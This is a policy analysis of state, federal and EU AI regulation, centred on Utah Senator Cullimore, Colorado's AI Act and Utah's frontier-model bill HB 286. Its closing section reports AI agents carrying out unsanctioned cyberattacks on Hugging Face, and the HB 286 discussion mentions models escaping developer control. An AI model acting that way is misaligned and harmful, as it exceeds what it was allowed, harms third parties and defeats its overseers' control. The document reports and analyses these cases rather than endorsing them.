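The applicant in the example can discover the mistake because she knows her own debts. Discrimination is much harder to notice, because a refused applicant sees only one result, while the pattern appears across thousands of results in data that the lender and the developer hold. If enforcement depends on her complaint, she may never have the evidence to make one. This seems to be the best reason to make companies test their systems in advance, and a rule that chatbots must identify themselves does nothing to make such discrimination easier to detect.

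Robert Rodriguez, the Denver Democrat who sponsored Colorado's Act, is, like Cullimore, the majority leader of his state's Senate. Both argue from past failures to regulate technology in time. In Pluribus News' *Lawmakers explore AI benefits, risks at national summit* (2024), Rodriguez said that the country had been too late on privacy, and that the longer legislators wait on AI, the more companies will say "this is how we've always done it". Cullimore concluded from such failures that a state should study AI early, while Rodriguez concluded that it should set duties early, before companies built their business around practices that a later law would have to undo.

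David Stauss, a lawyer who advises companies on privacy and AI, thinks waiting to regulate can hurt industry as well. He made the point alongside Rodriguez on a law firm's podcast, Regulatory Oversight's *AI, Algorithms, and Accountability* (2026). His example was data brokers, who traded personal information for years with little regulation and now face rules so heavy that he expects many to close.

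On the podcast, Rodriguez also defended the Act as modest. He expected AI systems to make errors and said the law was "really asking them to try". The Act's text largely supports him. If a company followed the Act's requirements, a court would presume it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. A company that found and fixed its own violation had a defence if it also followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk. Rodriguez took some definitions from the EU Act, but Colorado's Act had no equivalent of the EU's certification before sale.

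Evi Fuelle of Credo AI told Pluribus News that "businesses need certainty" and that guardrails provide it. Cullimore made a similar argument for Utah's approach. Credo AI helps companies adopt AI safely, so it stands to gain from rules that businesses need help to follow.

In practice, Colorado's Act gave businesses little certainty. Rodriguez recalled a member of a task force on the law who published photographs of medical equipment on a website, and whose lawyer had advised that the Act applied because it mentioned health care. Rodriguez thought this was plainly wrong and partly blamed lawyers, but he agreed the text needed to be clearer. He also admitted the sponsors had consulted the technology industry at length but small startups too little. Cullimore had found similar faults in his own 2024 law.

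### Whether such rules slow innovation

Neither Colorado's nor the EU's duties for high-risk systems have ever applied, so nobody has been able to measure their cost. The evidence consists of companies' expectations and experts' opinions.

Colorado companies expected the costs to be high. According to Axios' *Colorado's AI bill in national spotlight*, Governor Jared Polis signed the Act reluctantly in May 2024. A month later he and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, promised to overhaul it, citing complaints from companies that it was too burdensome. One critic, Bryan Leach, who runs the technology company Ibotta, wanted the world to know that Colorado was still the best place to start a business. A law can discourage investment before it takes effect, so these complaints deserve some weight, but they would deserve more if companies had shown what they spent or which products they gave up.

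The debate about Europe is mostly over why it trails the United States in AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told a congressional hearing in May 2025 that copying the EU Act would make America lose its lead. Gross asked two law professors, who doubted that the Act explains Europe's position. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley thought that Europe's weaker market for technology workers and its lack of financing mattered more, and that the law "hasn't really had the chance to have teeth yet". Peter Salib of the University of Houston thought the Act was a factor but noted that it had been in force for only about nine months.

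Europe was already behind when the EU AI Act came into force in the summer of 2024, so the simplest version of Thierer's case, that the Act caused the gap, is wrong. The Act may still widen the gap once all of its duties apply.

Salib's other remarks support Cullimore's case more. He regarded the Act as part of a long European tradition of strict digital rules, including the 2018 data protection law, and thought this tradition has "serious costs in terms of where innovation happens". He also believed that existing law could deal with discrimination by algorithms, and that the states' narrow, case-by-case AI laws had worked well. These views are close to Cullimore's, although Salib does not blame the AI Act alone for Europe's troubles.

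### Colorado's replacement and the EU's delay

Colorado's legislature postponed the 2024 Act's start date from February to 30 June 2026, then replaced the Act before it took effect. Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that xAI's lawsuit could delay it.

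The lawsuit has already weakened the new law. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) includes an April order that covers the 2024 Act and any replacement passed in the same session. The order bars the attorney general from pursuing violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or in the two weeks after the ruling. xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after Colorado finishes the rules implementing the law, and the docket showed no ruling by mid-November. Unless the court changes the order, a lender that breaks the new law on the day it takes effect may never face a penalty from the attorney general.

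The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments. The lender in the example must post a notice that it uses automated technology in its decisions. Within 30 days of refusing the applicant, it must explain what part the technology played. She can correct the mistaken debts and ask for a review by a trained person who can overrule the system, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must still tell customers about their training data and their system's known limits, but only if they sold or marketed the system for such decisions.

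For this applicant, the new law is nearly as good as the old one. It is much worse for someone a system rejects because of a hidden bias, since the law no longer requires anyone to look for the bias. Rodriguez objected to this when he presented the bill in May, saying it had been "whittled down to no testing, no requirements" (Chase Woodruff, 2026, *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*). He was right about the testing, but the law still includes rights to correction and human review.

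Colorado's new law is closer to Utah's than the old one was, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) calls it "lighter-touch". It relies on disclosure and existing discrimination law. Much like Utah's law, it bars companies from using their automated systems as an excuse for breaking other laws, but Colorado's ban is broader because it covers scoring systems as well as chatbots. Utah could adopt most of Colorado's law without abandoning Cullimore's distinction between development and use.

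Rodriguez blamed the retreat on the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies had spent, joking that it could have paid for a new wing of the Capitol. He also pointed to the Trump administration's different course on AI. Woodruff reported no spending figures, but some of the history fits Rodriguez's account. Polis followed a Colorado Chamber of Commerce recommendation in setting up the working group that drafted most of the bill, and the group's meetings were not fully public.

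But money is probably not the whole explanation. Polis had doubts from the start. Rodriguez conceded that parts of the law were unclear and too demanding for small firms, and in a 2025 special session he tried to cut it down to disclosures and a right to correct data. A consumer health group also helped negotiate the replacement and testified for it. Most likely, the Act had real flaws, and companies had the money and motive to press them until legislators gave up more than they needed to. Legislators could have clarified the definitions and exempted more small firms while keeping the duty to test for discrimination.

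Colorado's retreat from its AI Act supports Cullimore's warning that broad early rules are hard to write well and hard to sustain. Because Colorado never put the Act into practice, the retreat doesn't show that such rules stifle innovation or that Utah's rules protect people better.

The EU has delayed but not repealed its rules for high-risk AI systems. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses such as loan scoring, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. That partly supports the view in Utah's slides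 that a state should understand a technology before regulating it. From December 2027, the duties on loan scoring could provide the first direct evidence of what such rules cost lenders and whether they help borrowers.

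## Federal preemption and the 2026 bill on frontier AI developers

Cullimore also distinguishes between the development and use of AI when deciding which level of government should regulate it. In 2025 Congress and then President Trump tried to limit state AI laws, which raised the question of federal preemption, where federal law overrides state law. In 2026 Cullimore had to apply his reasoning to a bill from another Utah Republican that proposed rules for AI developers.

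### The moratorium and the executive order

The budget bill that the US House passed in May 2025 would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. A revised Senate version dropped the ban but reserved $500 million in AI infrastructure grants for states that paused enforcement of their AI laws. On 10 June, leaders of the Utah House and 62 state legislators sent Utah's members of Congress a letter opposing the moratorium. Doug Fiefia, a legislator and former Google employee, wrote the letter, and Cullimore signed it.

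Fiefia told KSL that the moratorium attacked states' rights, and that Utah would "not give over our control" because Washington wanted to win a race. Cullimore objected instead that the wording was too broad and that a budget bill of this kind is supposed to change the budget, not make policy. He would have accepted limits that applied only to foundational regulation.

Cullimore therefore wanted Congress to restrain states like California while leaving Utah alone. This position is consistent with his worry about one state's values shaping a product sold everywhere. But it requires Congress to draw the line between development and use where Utah would, and by his own account the moratorium had already failed to do so.

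Congress did not pass the moratorium. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and put some federal broadband money at risk for states with "onerous" laws. The law firm Mintz points out in *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* that an executive order does not preempt state law by itself, so the administration has to rely on existing federal statutes.

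Cullimore thought the order was aimed at other states and should not hinder Utah. He told Cabrera that its exceptions, including child safety, "seriously" reduced his concerns. He still worried about states losing their traditional role in regulating dealings between businesses and consumers, and he said it was "not proper" for any administration to use executive orders as legislation. Fiefia called the order "an overreaching act" that threatened states' funding without offering a federal standard to replace their laws.

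As Cabrera described them, the exceptions applied to the legislation that the administration would recommend to Congress. They did not stop the White House from opposing a state's child safety bill in the meantime, and two months later it opposed one in Utah.

### What HB 286 required

Fiefia introduced House Bill 286 (HB 286) in January 2026. According to the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the version that a House committee approved, it covered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The bill identified them by the computing power used in training, at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties applied only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. These companies would have had to:

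- write, publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks. The bill defined these as risks that a model would materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model might do so by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control;
- write, publish and follow a child protection plan if they ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users;
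- publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new or substantially modified model, and say how far outside evaluators took part;
- report safety incidents to Utah's AI office within 15 days, or to the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger;
- send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they used internally.

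The bill also prohibited developers from misleading the public about these risks and from punishing employees who reported dangers. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a company's first violation of the safety rules and $3 million for each later one. Companies could redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

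### Whether a safety plan dictates development

Cullimore objected to the bill within days of its release. He told Deseret News (2026) that Utah had always favoured "a super light touch on the technology and the development of AI". He feared that HB 286 would influence how companies create future models and said it could "conflict with the intent of the executive order". He said the bill needed work so that it would not dictate how companies develop their models, but he did not declare it dead.

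In *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*, Cabrera (2026) reported that Fiefia assured the House committee the bill would not touch development or micromanage algorithms. He said it asked companies to "just tell us how you're going to keep our kids safe", to explain how they would keep the public safe, and to report incidents.

The text of HB 286 supports Fiefia on the main point. The bill set no safety standard, required no state approval and did not prohibit the release of any model. Each company would have chosen its own tests and threshold for a dangerous capability.

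The bill did more than ask companies to "just tell us", because it required them to follow the plans they published. Suppose a company's plan promises not to release a model that can guide a novice in making a biological weapon until it has added safeguards. If tests show that a new model can do this, releasing it without the safeguards would break the law. The company could still avoid this by weakening its plan, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. The bill would therefore have relied more on public pressure than on commands.

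The plan also had to describe how the company used third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how it protected unreleased models from theft. A company that did neither would have had trouble writing an acceptable plan. Cullimore was right that HB 286 would influence development, but "dictate" is too strong because the bill let companies write most of their own rules.

Cullimore's objection also applies to only part of the bill. The internal-use reports concerned models that Utah consumers might never encounter, so he would not call them regulation of use. The child protection plan dealt with conversations between a company's own chatbot and minors, which is where he thinks states should regulate. He could have proposed keeping the child protection plan and dropping the reports.

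Cullimore's argument for the 2024 Act, that the state should learn about AI before restricting it, creates a further difficulty for him, because incident reports and risk summaries would help it learn. The learning laboratory gets information from companies that choose to approach it, while HB 286 would have required the largest developers to give information to the same office.

Other critics worried about competition. Cabrera reported that Republican leaders thought rules on development might drive companies to countries with laxer laws. HB 286 would have given companies little reason to move, since it defined a developer as anyone who trained a large enough model, wherever they were based. The bill also resembled an existing California law, so the companies it covered would have been writing much of the required material anyway. This overlap would have reduced both the added cost of the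 bill and its added benefit.

Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute argued that AI companies already respond quickly to market forces, and that Fiefia's bills relied on "speculative fears" and a few unrepresentative users. Market forces may well improve chatbots, since customers can leave, but they offer less protection against a catastrophe because most of the victims would not be the company's customers.

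Utah voters seemed to side with Fiefia. In a January 2026 poll by Public Opinion Strategies, more than 90% supported each component of HB 286, 71% worried that the state would regulate AI too little, and 61% opposed Trump's order. The poll may overstate support for regulation because two groups that campaign for AI safety laws, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, commissioned it, and because people readily support safety measures when they aren't told about the drawbacks.

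Deseret News' *Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law* (2026) reports a survey by the Sutherland Institute, a conservative Utah think tank, in which 47% of voters wanted "heavy" regulation of AI businesses and another 40% wanted "some". Yet 80% thought parents were primarily responsible for monitoring a child's use of AI, and only 3% named the state government. Voters clearly want AI companies regulated, but neither poll shows that they reject Cullimore's distinction between development and use.

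### How HB 286 died

The House committee recommended the bill 8–0 on 27 January. On 5 February the House "circled" the bill, or put it on hold, according to the bill history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). A week later, the White House issued *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), a one-sentence memo that gave no reasons. It said the administration was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, which it called "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda".

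The memo names no recipient. Axios' *Scoop*, which broke the story, described it as a letter to Cullimore, while Deseret News reported that it went to "top lawmakers". Axios also reported that White House officials had spent about two weeks urging Fiefia not to move the bill forward, without suggesting any change that would make it acceptable. The House put the bill on hold a week before the memo, so the memo could not have caused the hold, but those conversations may have.

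House Speaker Mike Schultz said he understood the administration's concerns about a state "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". That describes HB 286 poorly, because the bill placed no duties on the federal government, excluded the government's lawful activities from the definition of catastrophic risk and let companies redact material to protect national security. Schultz later gave a different reason, saying accurately that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids".

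Governor Cox objected to the White House's intervention. At a governors' event in Washington on 19 February, he argued that states should lead on AI policy, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Nine parents whose children had died or been harmed after extended use of AI-driven platforms called the bill "the bare minimum" and asked Cox, Cullimore and the other legislative leaders to reconsider it.

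On 3 March, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states told Trump in a letter that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing Utah and other states to abandon such bills. The same day, Cullimore repeated to Deseret News his objection that HB 286 departed from Utah's approach because it shaped a widely applicable technology instead of responding to a specific product. Busse agreed that the state should regulate how companies deploy AI, not how they develop it.

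Also on 3 March, the House sent the bill back to its Rules Committee, and it died there when the session ended on 6 March. HB 286 never reached the Senate, so Cullimore never voted on it.

Melissa McKay, an advocate for the bill, blamed the White House. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* quotes her as saying that the memo had created "enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it". She may be right about the bill, but the memo is not evidence that Cullimore helped to kill it. He had objected publicly about three weeks before the memo arrived, for reasons he had held since at least June 2025. His office did not respond to Axios' questions. The executive order did affect his thinking, because he cited a possible conflict with it in January.

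After the session, Fiefia said he would keep working with industry to refine the approach, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

### The companion chatbot bill

Cullimore much preferred Fiefia's other AI bill, HB 438, on companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance with users. In January he expected the Senate to support the bill because it focused on consumer protection, and he became its sponsor there.

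The bill required companion chatbots to label advertisements, avoid encouraging suicide or self-harm, and refer users who expressed suicidal thoughts to crisis services. According to the Better Utah Institute's summary, the final version also required chatbots to remind minors every three hours that they were talking to an AI. An earlier version had required a reminder every hour. Companies could not sell minors' data or aim advertisements at them without a parent's consent, and parents could set time limits or turn the chatbot off. The fine was up to $2,500 per violation, the same as in Cullimore's 2024 Act.

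The House passed HB 438 by 68 votes to 1 on 20 February, and a Senate committee recommended it 5–1. On the evening of 5 March, the day before the session ended, Cullimore proposed a fifth substitute version. It needed 15 votes to pass the Senate, but 12 senators voted for it, 15 voted against and 2 were absent.

Citizen Portal's *Votes at a glance* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the floor session, says that opponents feared the bill's definition would cover chatbots used for education and mental health. If the summary is accurate, HB 438 had the same problem with definitions as Colorado's AI Act and Cullimore's own 2024 law. Cullimore prefers to regulate how AI is used partly because such rules are narrower, but legislators still have to define the use, which can be as hard for a general-purpose technology as defining a dangerous model.

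Utah's legislature did not pass the bill, even though it fit Cullimore's principles, he sponsored it, and the White House's opposition was directed at another bill. The vote left Utah with a law on mental health chatbots, HB 452, but none written for chatbots that act as a teenager's friend or partner.

Cullimore had more success with SB 256, his bill to apply defamation law to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of a person. The Senate passed it unanimously in February. The bill would help people whose reputations are harmed but who cannot put a dollar figure on the damage. It also addressed part of his 2023 concern about disinformation by giving the person depicted a remedy.

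### AI as a "borderless technology"

In the last days of the session, a reporter asked legislative leaders whether they had done enough to regulate AI. Cullimore compared this to asking "have we done enough to regulate the internet?" He expected new bills on the use of AI almost every year and thought Utah had already dealt with some of the major identifiable harms. In *Has the legislature done enough to regulate AI?*, Ginos (2026) also quoted him on what should guide the state: "The North Star is that it's a borderless technology." He said Utah had to work out how to deal with such a technology while respecting the principles of federalism, and he thought the Trump administration was "aligned with that approach".

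This argument for national rules on AI development fits his willingness in 2025 to let Congress restrict foundational regulation. It is harder to reconcile with his hope that Utah's AI laws would become models for other states, because the chatbots those laws cover also operate across state lines. A company in California must follow Utah's disclosure rules when a customer in Salt Lake City uses its chatbot.

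Cullimore could answer that a company can cheaply add a notice for users in Utah but cannot sensibly train a separate model for them. That is a good reason for states not to set conflicting technical standards, but it is a weaker objection to HB 286, since a company can publish one safety plan to satisfy several states with similar laws. Differences in deadlines and definitions would still add to the cost. HB 286 let the AI office arrange alternative procedures for companies that met equivalent federal reporting requirements. A similar clause for other states' requirements would have removed much of the duplication.

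The argument also depends on Congress acting. Until it does, California can set the standard for the whole country, because a safety plan published for California is available to everyone. Cullimore has criticised California for imposing its values on other Americans, but if Utah stays out of this area, California will have more influence over it.

### Extreme risks

By September 2026 public concern about frontier AI had grown sharply. AI agents from OpenAI had carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the heads of several leading AI companies had called for a global slowdown. On 14 September Governor Cox asked Congress for a national framework for frontier AI. According to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*, he wanted mandatory incident reports, protection for employees who raise concerns,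 independent evaluation of the most advanced models, and a ban on selling China the components it needs, but he said he did not want a moratorium.

The first two of these proposals were also in HB 286, and the third involved more outside scrutiny than the bill did. Cox's position is compatible with Cullimore's view that rules on development should be federal, but the governor wants the federal government to impose duties much like those that Cullimore thought too intrusive for Utah. Trump rejected the idea the same day, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

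Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, was less alarmed than Cox. He told a legislative committee that week that it was reasonable to see AI far more capable than humans as dangerous, but that current systems posed no "real extinction level risk". KSL's *Does Utah need to plan for extinction risks due to AI?* reports that his office did not recommend an "extinction threat plan" and was watching the issue. Boyd said nobody knew whether companies had disclosed all the recent incidents. He suggested that legislators could protect whistleblowers and require companies to report their models' capabilities.

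Boyd's suggestions point to a gap in Utah's approach. Cullimore looks for a harm to consumers, studies it, and writes a narrow rule. This method suits therapy chatbots, which harm people one at a time and leave the state time to respond, but not catastrophic risks, because the first clear evidence could be the catastrophe itself. The agents in the recent attacks ran on models that the public could not use, so no rule about dealings with consumers would have applied to them.

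HB 286 might have helped here. It would have made a company report a loss of control over a model if the incident showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The company would have been the first to judge whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face met that test. The regular reports on internal use would have been harder to avoid, and Boyd's office would have learned from them about models that had not reached the market.

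Senator Dan McCay, a Republican, doubted that more government involvement would help. He argued that companies already face legal consequences if their technology causes harm, and that too much oversight could let Chinese laboratories get ahead. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but it works less well for the largest disasters, where the damage could exceed what a company can pay, and it gives the state no advance warning of a danger.
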